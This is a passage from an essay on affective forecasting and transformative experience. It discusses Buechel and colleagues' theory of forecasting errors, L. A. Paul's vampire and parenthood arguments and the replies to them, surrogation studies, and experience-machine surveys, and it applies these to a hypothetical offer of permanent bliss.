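The forecasters expected distance to weaken their reactions, but it had no significant effect on how the readers reacted. As a result, the forecasters underestimated the reaction to the fictional story by more than two points. They were almost right about the ten-year-old story and made a larger error with the recent one, overestimating the reaction to it. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that people exaggerate the effect of distance than that they generally underestimate reactions to distant events.

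The forecasters had just read the story themselves, so they must have had some idea how sad it was. Ebert and Meyvis think the forecasters went wrong because they didn't realize how absorbing it is to read a story. An absorbed reader has little attention left for the fact that the girl never existed. Morewedge and colleagues explained their potato chip results the same way.

Experiments with prizes support this explanation. People expected to be less happy about winning a prize if they had to wait six weeks for it, but when they won, the wait made less difference than they had expected. Later, when the winners were less absorbed, those who had to wait were less happy than those who didn't. People may therefore mispredict how they will feel in the first few minutes but correctly predict how they will feel for the rest of the day.

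### What decides the direction of the error

Buechel, Morewedge and Zhang (2016), in *Impact bias or underestimation*, extended this idea into a theory of when people overestimate and when they underestimate. They argue that forecasters pay more attention than experiencers to facts about an event, such as its size or probability. An actual experience is more intense than an imagined one, so it leaves less attention for such facts. Forecasters therefore exaggerate the difference these facts make.

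Suppose people predict a happiness of 3 for winning $10, 6 for $50 and 9 for $90, but would feel 5, 6 and 7. They underestimate their happiness with the small prize by two points, predict it correctly for the middle one and overestimate it for the large one by two points. The table shows whether each fact should raise or lower a forecast.

| Fact about the event | Pushes toward overestimation | Pushes toward underestimation |
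|---|---|---|
| Size | Large | Small |
| Duration | Long | Short |
| Probability beforehand | Unlikely | Likely |
| Psychological distance | Near | Distant |

Probability works this way because people expect a surprise to affect them more. Winning $100 against the odds seems more exciting than winning $100 that was almost certain.

*More Intense Experiences, Less Intense Forecasts* (Buechel, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) reports six experiments on probability. Forecasters overestimated how much the probability of an outcome would affect people's feelings about it, whether the outcome was good or bad. This difference between forecasters and experiencers disappeared when the researchers either distracted forecasters from the probability or drew experiencers' attention to it, so attention seems to be at least part of the cause.

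*Impact bias or underestimation* reports later experiments that combined two facts about an event, both of which should lead to the same prediction error. People underestimated how strongly they would feel about winning a small prize they expected to win, and overestimated how strongly they would feel about winning a large prize they didn't expect. They also underestimated their reaction to a short unpleasant video about an event that was distant in time, and overestimated their reaction to a long one about a near event. These results show that the way people predict their feelings can lead to both errors. But the events were prizes and videos, so it is unclear how well the theory applies to changes that last for years.

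The theory is also harder to use when an event has features that favor opposite errors. If an operation is next week and will almost certainly succeed, its nearness favors overestimating its effect, but the high chance of success favors underestimating it. Buechel and colleagues expect smaller errors in such cases. To predict the direction of the error, we would have to know how much weight forecasters give to each feature.

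Moeck and colleagues ran into this problem when they used the theory to predict errors about the event people were least looking forward to that day. They expected people to overestimate their negative feelings, partly because the events were near and likely to happen, and found a slight overestimate. But they describe the theory as predicting overestimation for highly probable events, whereas Buechel and colleagues predict it for improbable ones. In the original theory, the high probability of these events and the mildness of many of them should favor underestimation, and only their nearness clearly favors overestimation. The result is therefore weak support for the theory at best. Moeck and colleagues also didn't compare likely events with unlikely ones, or near events with distant ones, so they couldn't test the separate effects of probability and nearness.

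### Underestimating a pain and overestimating its effects

A person can show both an empathy gap and the impact bias in the same forecast, even though the first makes people expect too little feeling and the second too much. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) note that the impact bias occurs even when forecasters aren't in a particularly hot or cold state, so the two errors probably have different causes.

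Suppose Ruth learns she has a condition that causes short attacks of severe pain, and predicts her average mood for the next month on a scale from 0 to 10. She expects her mood to be 3 when she is focused on the pain and 6 the rest of the time. She also expects to focus on the pain half the time, so she forecasts 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5. The attacks turn out to be worse than she imagined, and her mood when she focuses on them is 1. But she focuses on them only a tenth of the time, so her average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.5. She underestimated how bad the pain would feel but overestimated how much it would lower her average mood.

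If the pain were constant and took up 90 per cent of her attention, her average mood would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5. Her forecast of 4.5 would be 3 points too high, because she would have underestimated both how strong the pain was and how much of her attention it took up. People are therefore most likely to underestimate the overall effect of a pain they have never had when it is both intense and hard to ignore.

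## Experiences unlike any before: can their feel be predicted?

Most of the forecasts described so far err in a consistent direction. Football fans overestimate how good a win will feel, and smokers who aren't craving a cigarette underestimate how strong the craving will be. Researchers who know how far off such forecasts usually are can correct them. But a forecast can also fail because the forecaster has nothing to base it on.

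Suppose Ruth's neighbor has stayed at dozens of seaside hotels and always overestimates how much he will enjoy them by 2 points on a 10-point scale. Subtracting 2 makes his forecasts accurate. His sister, who has been blind from birth, predicts that she would rate seeing a sunset 7 out of 10. She may be right, but nobody can tell from her past experience whether to raise or lower her estimate. She would do better to give a wide range and look for evidence that narrows it.

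Relative accuracy can reveal this difference. The neighbor's forecasts rank his hotels perfectly, but pure guesses would not correlate with what people later felt.

### Dracula's offer

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* that people face some of the largest decisions of their lives without the knowledge they need. Paul's (2019) *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* introduces the problem with a story in which Dracula offers a person one chance to become a vampire. The vampires this person has met are charming and all recommend it. A friend who has already accepted admits that drinking blood used to seem disgusting to him. He is sure the person will be happy as a vampire too, but says that nobody can understand the value of being one without becoming one.

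Becoming a vampire would teach a person what being a vampire is like, which they couldn't have learned otherwise, and would permanently change what they care about. Paul calls an experience transformative if it does both. Tasting durian, a strong-smelling tropical fruit, usually does only the first.

Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. A childless person can read about lost sleep and talk to friends who are parents, but Paul thinks this can't convey what living with their own child would be like. They also don't know what kind of person they will become, because parenthood may change their priorities.

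Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, criticize the argument and set it out in five steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Some choices, such as whether to have a child, may lead to a kind of experience that the person has never had.
2. The person can't know beforehand what that experience is like.
3. Someone who doesn't know what an experience is like can't rationally judge its subjective value, meaning how good it would be for them to live through it.
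4. Someone who can't judge this value can't rationally choose between options that might lead to the experience.
5. So people can't make these choices rationally.

The usual support for the second step is a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learned everything about color from black-and-white books and television. It seems she still doesn't know what it is like to see red. Paul adds that Mary can't tell whether red will delight or frighten her. Even if she knew that it would bring her joy, she wouldn't know what it is like to feel joy while seeing red. Paul concludes that Mary can't know the value of the experience either, which is the third step.

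The fourth step concerns expected value, the standard method for choosing under uncertainty. It multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose Tom rates his life without children at 6. He thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that he would have an easy child and a 20 per cent chance that he would have a difficult one. The expected value of having a child is then

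0.8 × v(easy) + 0.2 × v(difficult)

Tom has the probabilities, but if Paul is right he can't fill in either value, so he has nothing to compare with 6.

Tom might try to decide on other grounds, such as money or duty to his family. According to Villiger's *Transformative Experience* (2024), Paul replies that the unknown value could be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything he does know. Paul's conclusion applies only to people who care what the experience will be like, so someone who has a child purely to continue a dynasty doesn't face the problem.

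### Knowing that something is good without knowing its feel

Dougherty and colleagues reject the third step because what an experience is like differs from how valuable it is. Two people can taste the same sugar and value the taste differently. Someone who has never spent a year in solitary confinement doesn't know what it is like but can be confident that it would be terrible.

People can get evidence about an experience's value from others who have had it. In one example, a funfair visits Mary's town with a Mystery Closet, which gives customers an experience that almost nobody has had before. Thousands have tried it, and all of them greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent reason to go in.

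Mixed reports can also guide a choice. If half the people who try durian quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, Mary can give each reaction a probability of 50 per cent. Suppose liking it would be worth 4 to her and nausea would be worth −2. The expected value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, so she has some reason to try it, although she may decline if she dislikes risk.

New experiences also tend to resemble familiar ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several versions of this reply. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who helped to raise a much younger sibling has some evidence of what being a parent is like. Nathaniel Sharadin points out that graduate students already know how it feels to lose sleep and money, as new parents do. Amy Kind thinks that a person with a good imagination could start from babysitting and gradually work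 up to imagining parenthood. Someone who has eaten red and green grapes can make a similar inference about how a yellow one tastes.

If Paul's argument worked, it would apply to far more than a few momentous choices. Dougherty and colleagues point out that nearly every decision carries some chance of a new experience. Mary's first date, for example, might eventually lead to a child, so by Paul's reasoning she would need to know the value of parenthood before agreeing to go. This is a good reason to suspect that the argument has a faulty step, though it doesn't show which one.

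These replies concern how an experience feels, but changes in what a person cares about need a different answer. Richard Pettigrew proposes collecting statistics on those changes too. If 95 per cent of new parents wished they were childless again, a prospective parent could expect a 95 per cent chance of coming to wish the same. The person would then choose by weighting and combining the values of their past, present and future selves.

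Other philosophers argue that people can choose without knowing the subjective value. Rachel McKinnon's example is a trans person who is severely depressed and at risk of suicide. This person may not know what life after transition will be like, but the alternative is bad enough to make transition a rational choice. Villiger rejects the general claim and agrees with Paul that an unknown subjective value can always outweigh the values a person can assess. That seems exaggerated for durian, because a bad mouthful is over in a minute, but it is more plausible for permanent bliss, since an intense lifelong feeling might be worth more than anything else in Ruth's life.

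### What Paul says in reply

Paul answers that people who rely on testimony and statistics are no longer choosing on the basis of what the experience would be like. She thinks a choice this personal should be authentic, which requires the person to work out its value by imagining the life themselves. Other people can report what parenthood was like for them, but not what it will be like for Tom. She also objects that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future self like a stranger whose interests they have to balance against their own.

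Paul replies to Harman that someone with enough similar experience may have known what parenthood would be like, in which case it wasn't transformative for that person. This answer is consistent, but it weakens the argument. If a choice is transformative only when the chooser lacks similar experience, then parenthood may be transformative for only some people, and Tom has to find out whether he is one of them.

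Her own solution is that a person can choose for the sake of discovery. Tom can't know whether life with a child would be good, but he can ask himself whether he wants to find out. According to Villiger, few philosophers have accepted this. If an unknown subjective value can outweigh money and duty, it can presumably outweigh the value of discovery too. Discovery also doesn't help someone choose between two new lives, because both would reveal something.

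The demand for authenticity is about whose judgment a decision expresses, and a judgment borrowed from others can still be accurate. A patient who has an operation because it relieved pain in nine out of ten earlier patients may have chosen less authentically, in Paul's sense, than one who tried to imagine the result, but the first patient's forecast has a better basis. So a person who can't imagine an experience may still have other evidence about how it will feel, though how good that evidence is depends on the case.

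### Are forecasts worse the first time?

Villiger reports that a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022) found that people's forecasts were no worse for transformative experiences than for familiar ones. If novelty removed the basis for forecasts, they should have been much worse.

Familiarity with an experience may help people predict their feelings less than it should. Dialysis patients know what dialysis is like, yet they overestimated how much happier they would be without it. People also tend to misremember their forecasts as closer to what they later felt, so they don't notice how wrong they were or adjust their next forecast.

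The result is evidence against the idea that people can never predict how a first experience will feel. But two sets of forecasts can be equally inaccurate even if one reflects a consistent bias and the other guesswork. Researchers also can't check a forecast unless someone later has the experience, so their data come from events such as illness or parenthood, which have a good deal in common with ordinary life, and can't include a state that nobody has been in.

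### Asking a stranger

Surrogation means using the report of someone who has already had an experience to predict how it will feel to oneself. Daniel Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth, Rebecca Eyre and Timothy Wilson tested it in 2009 with speed dates. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, 33 female students each spent five minutes with one of eight men and rated how much they enjoyed it.

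Before the date, some women saw the man's photograph and a profile listing details such as his age, height, hometown and favorite film. Others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of her date with the same man. After making their forecasts, the women received whichever information they had missed, so they all knew the same things when the date began. Forecasts based on another woman's rating had an average error 49 per cent smaller than those based on the profile (Time, 2009).

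The women didn't expect this. Three quarters thought the profile was the better guide to the date they had just had, and 84 per cent said they would rather rely on a profile to predict a date with someone else.

In a second experiment, on reactions to criticism, 88 students each wrote a story, supposedly so that another student could use it to classify their personality. All received the least flattering of three types, described as including people whose partners tend to leave them for someone more suitable. Beforehand, some had predicted their reaction from descriptions of the three types, and others from one earlier student's report of how the bad result had felt. The average error was 63 per cent smaller for those who read the report. Again, when the researchers described the experiment to 63 other students, most thought the descriptions would be more useful than the report.

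The speed-dating comparison included only 25 women, and it may not show that they learned anything about a particular man. Suppose four women would enjoy their dates at 70, 75, 80 and 85, but each predicts 50 because she expects speed dating to be awkward. Their average error is 27.5. If someone tells all four that the typical rating is 77, and they predict that, their average error falls to 5. They have learned only that speed dates are more fun than they thought. The women who saw profiles did underestimate their enjoyment, so another woman's rating may have helped partly by correcting this pessimism.

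Someone facing an unfamiliar experience, though, may not know how people typically react to it. Other people's reports also reflect things that forecasters leave out. In an earlier experiment by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson, people received a prize and then did a tedious task. Some forecasters knew what the prize was, and they predicted their later feelings badly, apparently because they thought about the prize and forgot about the task. Others knew only how an earlier participant had felt, and they made accurate forecasts because that feeling already reflected both the prize and the task.

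This may make surrogation more useful than trying to imagine the future more accurately. Harvard Gazette (2009) describes attempts to improve people's imagination as generally unsuccessful, although the diary exercise for football fans seemed to help.

In everyday life, people usually know something about an event as well as how others felt about it. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings*, tested whether people use both. In the first of five studies, 591 people imagined having kidney disease and predicted their happiness a year later on a scale from 1 to 9. Some learned the actual average rating from ten patients, which was 6.5. They made happier forecasts than people who read only a description of dialysis, but the rating had less effect on those who also read the description. Even people who were given only the rating expected to be less happy than the patients.

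Participants may have guessed that the illness was serious, so Walsh and Ayton invented one called piciloma and told people that sufferers reported an average happiness of 3, 5 or 7. People who heard 3 predicted that they would be happier than the sufferers, and people who heard 7 predicted that they would be less happy. These adjustments were no different when the number of sufferers was 1,000 instead of 10, so worry about a small sample doesn't explain them. They also persisted on a longer scale, which left more room above and below the reported figures.

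Walsh and Ayton treat the adjustment as a mistake, and it probably is one for someone who has no reason to think they differ from the average sufferer. The studies show that people give some weight to other people's feelings but still treat themselves as partly an exception. They can't show how accurate anyone's forecast was, because none of these participants went on to have the illness.

### From durian to permanent bliss

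Durian is an easy case for surrogation, which means using other people's reports of an experience to predict how it will feel to you. Millions of people have eaten durian, and it didn't change what they care about. Mary can ask people who share her tastes in other foods, and if their answers mislead her, she has only eaten a mouthful of something she dislikes.

A prospective parent also has plenty of people to ask, but their answers vary more and depend more on who they are. The philosopher Sarah Moss illustrates the problem with an example about childbirth. Suppose half of all women who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural (an injection that numbs the lower body) do. A woman who plans to decline one shouldn't assume she has a 50 per cent chance of a miraculous birth. Tom may not know which of his traits put him in a group that usually reacts differently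 to parenthood, so even good statistics might not apply to him.

Most parents chose to have children, which may make them a poor guide for someone who is reluctant. The John Templeton Foundation describes a project in which Paul and a colleague, Xie, survey expecting parents before and after the birth. This design lets researchers compare the same person's values at both times, which they can't do with parents' testimony alone.

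The feel of a new sense is even harder to predict. Tom can build on babysitting, but a person who has never seen has nothing similar to build on, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats gaining or losing a sense as the case where appeals to imagination are weakest. Sighted people have a related problem with blindness. The Happier Lives Institute notes that they tend to imagine becoming blind rather than being blind. Reports of happiness could help in both cases because they don't require anyone to convey what sight is like. People who have lived both with and without the sense are the most useful informants, but there are fewer of them, and how they fared may depend on whether their surroundings suited them.

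Nobody can describe permanent bliss from experience. People have felt intense pleasure for minutes or hours, and Dougherty and colleagues use drug highs as an example of an experience that others can judge from testimony. But someone whose high has ended can't report what an endless one is like, or how thirty years of bliss would affect a friendship.

Ruth's own happy hours have the same limitation. Randell (2023) argues in *Familiar transformative experiences* that a person can learn something new from even a familiar feeling when a change in their perspective or social surroundings lets them appreciate parts of it that they had missed. Ruth knows what an hour of joy is like among ordinary moods. Joy might feel different without them, and she can't tell from her memories how.

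She does know something about permanent bliss, however, because she can learn as much from the terms of the offer as Mary learns from the customers of the Mystery Closet. But she still has no basis for saying how much better permanent bliss would be than her present life, or what she would come to care about.

### When informants approve of what changed them

Suppose the doctor did have earlier patients, and all of them told Ruth to accept. Paul questions this kind of advice by asking whether anyone should trust a vampire's recommendation to become one. Vampires may be dishonest, but even an honest one may approve of being a vampire because the bite changed what he wants.

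A calculation shows when approval counts as evidence. Ruth wants to know whether the new life would be good by the standards she has now, and she begins by thinking that the chance is 50 per cent. Suppose 95 per cent of patients would approve if it were good by their old standards and 20 per cent would approve if it weren't. After hearing one patient approve, she should raise her estimate to

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 83 per cent

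But suppose the treatment makes 95 per cent of patients approve whether or not it is good by her standards. Her estimate should then be 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.95), which is still 50 per cent. A thousand approving patients wouldn't raise it, because she would expect the same approval in either case. In the Mystery Closet, unanimous approval is good evidence only if the closet doesn't change the customers' values.

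A changed person can still report their feelings accurately. If a patient says she has felt wonderful every day for ten years, Ruth may have no reason to doubt it. But if the patient adds that this was worth losing interest in her work, she is judging the loss by her new values. The offer already guarantees the good feeling, so Ruth mainly needs advice about whether it is worth what she would give up. The treatment may have made the patients' testimony less reliable on that question.

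Some changes of values don't make a person a worse judge. A father who cared only about his career before his daughter was born may have learned that other things matter too. From the outside, it can be hard to tell this from a change that merely made him content with what he had. Checking whether anyone regrets the change can help. Paul acknowledges that some parents find that the joys don't make up for the difficulties. Parenthood therefore doesn't produce approval automatically, and the approval of other parents keeps some value as evidence. If vampires never regret the change, their approval is weaker evidence, because becoming a vampire may produce it automatically.

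Pettigrew's method would count both sets of values, but someone has to choose the weights. Suppose Ruth now rates a life of permanent bliss at 3 and her ordinary life at 6. If she accepted, her later self would rate the blissful life at 10. If she refused, her values wouldn't change and she would still rate her ordinary life at 6. Giving her later self a weight of w, bliss comes out ahead if

3 × (1 − w) + 10 × w > 6

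which is true when w is greater than 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Equal weights favor the treatment, and a modest preference for her present values favors refusing it. More data about how patients feel wouldn't settle which weight is right. The calculation also assumes that a 10 from her later self means the same as a 10 from her present self, and Paul doubts that such comparisons are reliable.

### A judge who has lived both lives

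If real informants are unreliable, we can imagine a perfectly informed one. Some philosophers have held that what is good for a person is what they would want for themselves if they fully knew what each possible life was like. Ruth could then ask what she would choose after living both the ordinary life and the blissful one.

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) criticized this kind of ideal judge. Villiger counts both among the philosophers who discussed transformative experiences before Paul. Sobel described "revelatory experiences", after which people see importance in facts they already knew but had been "dead to". An ideal judge therefore can't just read a complete description of each life, because the description might leave her unmoved by things she would care about if she had lived that life.

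But living both lives may change the person who judges them. Suppose one version of Ruth lives forty years of bliss and then forty ordinary years, while another lives them in the opposite order. The first might end up longing for the bliss she lost, and the second might barely remember why she once worried about her daughter. Both have had the same experiences, so if they disagree about which life is better, the reason can't be missing information.

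Erasing Ruth's memory between the two lives and restoring everything at the end would remove the effect of order, but she would still need values by which to compare the lives. The values she held in each life might favor that life. Not knowing certain things is also part of some lives. Ruth's ordinary life includes hoping that her daughter will be all right, and a judge who already knows how everything turned out can't have that hope in the same way.

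A judge who has experienced both options is still useful for choices that don't change a person's values. Someone who has tasted both durian and mango is a better judge of which they prefer than someone who has tasted neither. But permanent bliss might change a person's values, and then even a judge with complete experience would need a reason to prefer one set of values to the other.

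## Do these errors make judgments about permanent bliss unreliable?

Suppose Ruth turns down the doctor's treatment. A critic who has read the research on affective forecasting might dismiss her refusal with this argument:

1. People judge permanent bliss by forecasting how it would feel.
2. Forecasts of this kind are systematically wrong, which means they tend to err in a consistent direction.
3. A judgment that rests on systematically wrong forecasts is unreliable.

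If all three premises are true, judgments about permanent bliss are unreliable. This would apply to people who accept the treatment as well as people who refuse it, since both have to imagine something they have never felt. Their unreliability wouldn't show that Ruth should have accepted, because an unreliable judgment isn't evidence for or against accepting.

### Refusals that don't depend on a forecast

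The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known reason to doubt that people judge bliss only by how it would feel. In *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974), he imagines a machine that can give people any experience they want. While floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, they believe they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others.

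Nozick thought we would refuse to enter the machine, and he suggested three reasons. We want to write a novel ourselves, not just feel as if we were writing it. We care what kind of person we are, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. And we don't want to be confined to a world that people have made. None of these reasons is a prediction that life in the machine would feel bad, so none could be a forecasting error.

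In a later version, from 1989, Nozick asks what we would wish for our children. Few parents would want a child to have a happy life that depended on deception, with friends who only pretended to admire the child's work and a spouse who was secretly unfaithful. The parents object to this life even though they know from the description that it feels good from the inside.

Nozick also doubts that we want to be happy all the time, since we want other feelings too, such as being deeply moved by tragedy. Someone who refuses permanent bliss for this reason is thinking about how life would feel, but they may predict the feeling of bliss accurately and still prefer a wider range of feelings.

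Surveys suggest that people refuse for a mixture of reasons. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students (84 per cent) preferred reality after reading Nozick's original scenario. Some mentioned their responsibilities to other people. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused seemed not to accept the scenario's assumptions, for example because they worried that the machine would break down or fail to provide the promised bliss. Nine per cent of those who refused objected to a detail of the 1974 version, in which people leave the tank every two years to choose their next experiences. They said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing."

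The premise that people judge bliss by predicting how it would feel is therefore true of only some people. The proportion is uncertain because people can't always tell why they made a choice. Weijers acknowledges that some of the students may have judged intuitively and found a reason afterwards.

### A preference for the life one already has

Some refusals may have less to do with feelings or values than with status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes students who were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. About half should have received the one they liked less, but only about 10 per cent swapped.

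To test whether this bias affects answers about the experience machine, Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked students to imagine that a man in sunglasses comes to the door, explains that their whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether they would like to be unplugged. De Brigard gave three versions to 24 students each. One didn't describe their real life, in another they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and in the third they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

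Weijers tried to remove the bias rather than reverse it. His students read about a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. They then said which life would be best for Boris from then on. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy in either life. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019) tested whether people would be more willing to enter a machine if their family and friends had all entered machines of their own. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill.

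| Study | Choice | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 79 students | Nozick's machine or their own life | 16% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | The machine they were in or an undescribed real life | 46% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | The machine they were in or a real prison | 87% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | The machine they were in or real wealth in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, about 80 students | For Boris, a more enjoyable machine or reality | 55% |
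| Rowland, 81 people online | For Boris, an equally enjoyable machine or reality | 10% |
| Weijers, 140 people online | A more enjoyable machine or their own life | 42% |
| Weijers, 101 people online | The same, with family and friends already in machines | 68% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A pill | 53% |

De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. If they cared mainly about reality, most of those who were told nothing about their real life, or told that they were wealthy in it, should have wanted to leave the machine. But the groups were so small that the difference between 54 and 50 per cent wanting to leave is a single student. Rowland also points out that De Brigard didn't eliminate status quo bias, because people in his scenarios are already in the machine, so the bias favors staying.

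Weijers's results give a better idea of how much status quo bias matters. The share of people choosing the machine rose by roughly 40 percentage points between Nozick's scenario and the story about Boris. Weijers attributes 16 points to removing distractions from the original scenario, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to the stranger having already spent half his life in a machine. Only the last change was purely about the status quo, but choosing for a stranger may also have reduced the bias, since people weren't being asked to give up their own lives. The bias might therefore account for between 12 and 24 points, a substantial part of the rise but not all of it.

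Some apparent bias may also be loyalty. The philosopher Basil Smith argues that people who refuse to leave a familiar life are rationally protecting particular people and places. Weijers's later results support this view. He told people to ignore how their choice would affect their families, yet the share who accepted the machine rose from 42 to 68 per cent when their families were already in machines. Many apparently wanted to keep these relationships for themselves.

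Rowland's study suggests that people value reality as well as pleasure. When Boris would be equally happy either way, 73 of 81 people chose reality for him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A more serious problem is that people could choose reality without giving up any of Boris's happiness. Even someone nearly certain that only pleasure matters would then have a reason to choose reality, in case they are wrong. The study is therefore good evidence that reality counts for something, but poor evidence about how much pleasure people would give up for it.

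The pill is closer to active bliss than the machine, because it changes how people feel without giving them false beliefs about the world. Just over half accepted it. Hindriks and Douven also offered a pill that improved general functioning, and 89 per cent accepted that. Passive bliss seems much less popular. In a survey by Kelly Inglis, only about 5 per cent thought it would be a good future if everyone were connected to a machine that gave them pure pleasure with no simulated world. But that question was about all of humanity, and some people who dislike such a future might still want the machine for themselves. These answers differ too much to treat a refusal of Nozick's machine as a refusal of every kind of bliss.

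### Why these surveys can't reveal a forecasting error

Nobody has lived in an experience machine, so forecasts of how it would feel can't be checked against experience. The researchers didn't collect such forecasts either, because they asked people which life they would choose or recommend rather than how good each life would feel.

Status quo bias doesn't fill this gap, because it can lead people to refuse even when they forecast their feelings correctly. Weijers links the bias to loss aversion. Suppose a man correctly predicts that a new life would bring him 30 points of extra pleasure and that losing his old one would take away 20. He would be 10 points better off, but if he counts the loss double, he calculates 30 − 2 × 20 = −10 and refuses.

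Whether he has made a forecasting error depends on why he doubled the loss. If he expects to feel it twice as strongly as he will, he is making the mistake that Kermer and colleagues found in their gamblers. If he predicts the feeling correctly but gives it extra weight in his decision, he has made no forecasting error. We can't tell which explanation is right from a survey that records only his refusal.

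He might also refuse the machine out of caution. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) lists risk aversion alongside status quo bias as a possible reason for refusing. Giving up a familiar life for one that can't be tried first is risky, and it is reasonable to demand a larger expected benefit before making an irreversible choice.

Researchers could study people's forecasts without building a machine by telling them that life in it would feel like 95 on a scale from 0 to 100, then asking them to predict their own rating. Someone who answered 70 would either doubt the description or think they were an exception to it. Someone who answered 95 but still refused to enter would have a reason other than a low forecast.

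Existing data on who accepts the experience machine don't settle whether these errors make judgments about permanent bliss unreliable. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, reports that people who had felt depressed for more of the past week were more likely to plug in. He tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so the finding may be due to chance. Even if the finding is real, depressed people may have forecast the machine as accurately as anyone else but had more to gain from it.

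Smith also objects that people filling in a survey can't put themselves in the state of mind of someone who really faces the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this detachment is an advantage, because strong emotions would make people less rational. Detachment may well help people decide what matters to them, but it probably doesn't help them predict an intense feeling, since people tend to have trouble doing that when they are calm.

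### Which errors could affect a forecast of bliss

The claim that people systematically mispredict how they will feel comes from studies of ordinary events. Each error would affect judgments about permanent bliss only if the conditions that produce it are present there too.

The usual reason to lower an optimistic forecast of happiness is that the feeling will fade. Permanent bliss would not fade, so lowering an accurate forecast of it for that reason would make the forecast too low.

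Focalism could make Ruth expect too much from active bliss. Suppose her life now averages 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the treatment would add 20 points to every moment. Her average would be 80, and a quarrel that now feels like 30 would feel like 50. If she pictures only the wonderful moments and forgets the quarrels, she will expect more than 80. She couldn't make this mistake about passive bliss, because her mood would stay at the same level whatever happened.

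She could also focus on losing her work and her ordinary life with her daughter, and picture herself missing them every day in passive bliss. But under the offer she would feel intensely good every day, so future misery isn't a reason to refuse it, though she may have other excellent reasons not to give these things up.

Active bliss would let Ruth keep her work and her daughter, so she would lose less. An old friend might find her constant good mood tiring and stop calling. Ruth might overestimate how much this would hurt by overlooking that she would be busy with other things (focalism) and would eventually decide that the friendship had run its course (immune neglect). Passive bliss contains no disappointment, so immune neglect would not distort her prediction of how it would feel. Immune neglect can also make accepting the treatment seem better, if it leads Ruth to expect lifelong regret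 after a refusal.

Projection bias and the empathy gap probably make people underestimate how good bliss would feel. If the treatment would change what Ruth enjoys, judging it by her present tastes could make it seem less enjoyable than it would be. Someone in an ordinary mood may also fail to imagine how strong a much more intense feeling would be. Most of the evidence for empathy gaps concerns hunger, craving and pain, so extending it to intense pleasure is a guess.

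Buechel and colleagues' theory gives conflicting predictions about permanent bliss. They found that people tend to overestimate their reactions to large or long events, and bliss is both intense and long-lasting. But bliss is also remote and hypothetical, which favors underestimation. The table omits this theory because nobody knows which of these features would matter more.

| Error | Condition | Direction | Active or passive bliss |
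|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen adaptation | The good feeling fades | None, since bliss doesn't fade | Neither |
| Expecting bliss to fade anyway | Past pleasures guide the forecast | Toward refusing | Both |
| Focalism about the bliss | Other events still affect mood | Toward accepting | Active |
| Focalism about the losses | Losses affect mood less than expected | Toward refusing | Both, especially passive |
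| Immune neglect about the losses | A loss hurts, but the person can reinterpret it | Toward refusing | Active |
| Immune neglect about refusing | The person would come to terms with refusing | Toward accepting | Both |
| Projection bias | Bliss would change the person's tastes, and seems less enjoyable by present ones | Toward refusing | Both |
| Empathy gap | Bliss is far stronger than the present mood | Toward refusing | Both, especially ecstatic bliss |

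More of these errors favor refusing permanent bliss than accepting it, but their total effect is unknown, because one large error could outweigh several small ones and no one has measured any of them in this case. The premise that forecasts of bliss are systematically wrong is therefore plausible for some parts of those forecasts, and the most familiar correction, for adaptation, doesn't apply at all.

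### How two errors could produce a refusal

Suppose Ruth's ordinary life feels like 60 out of 100, and passive bliss would feel like 95. Judged by her present tastes, however, it would be worth only 60, because she can't see how lying somewhere comfortable could be any better than the life she has. If her projection bias has a strength (α) of 0.4, similar to the values implied by the studies of snacks and coffee mugs, she forecasts

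0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 60 = 81

This is 14 points too low, but it is still well above 60. If only feelings mattered to her, she would accept.

Now suppose she also expects to miss her work and friends so badly that her life would feel 30 points worse. She would never feel this loss, but it lowers her forecast to 81 − 30 = 51. Since 51 is less than 60, she refuses a life that would feel 35 points better than her own.

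She would have accepted if she had made only one of these mistakes. With projection bias alone, she would have forecast 81. If she had predicted only the loss, she would have forecast 95 − 30 = 65. Both forecasts are higher than 60.

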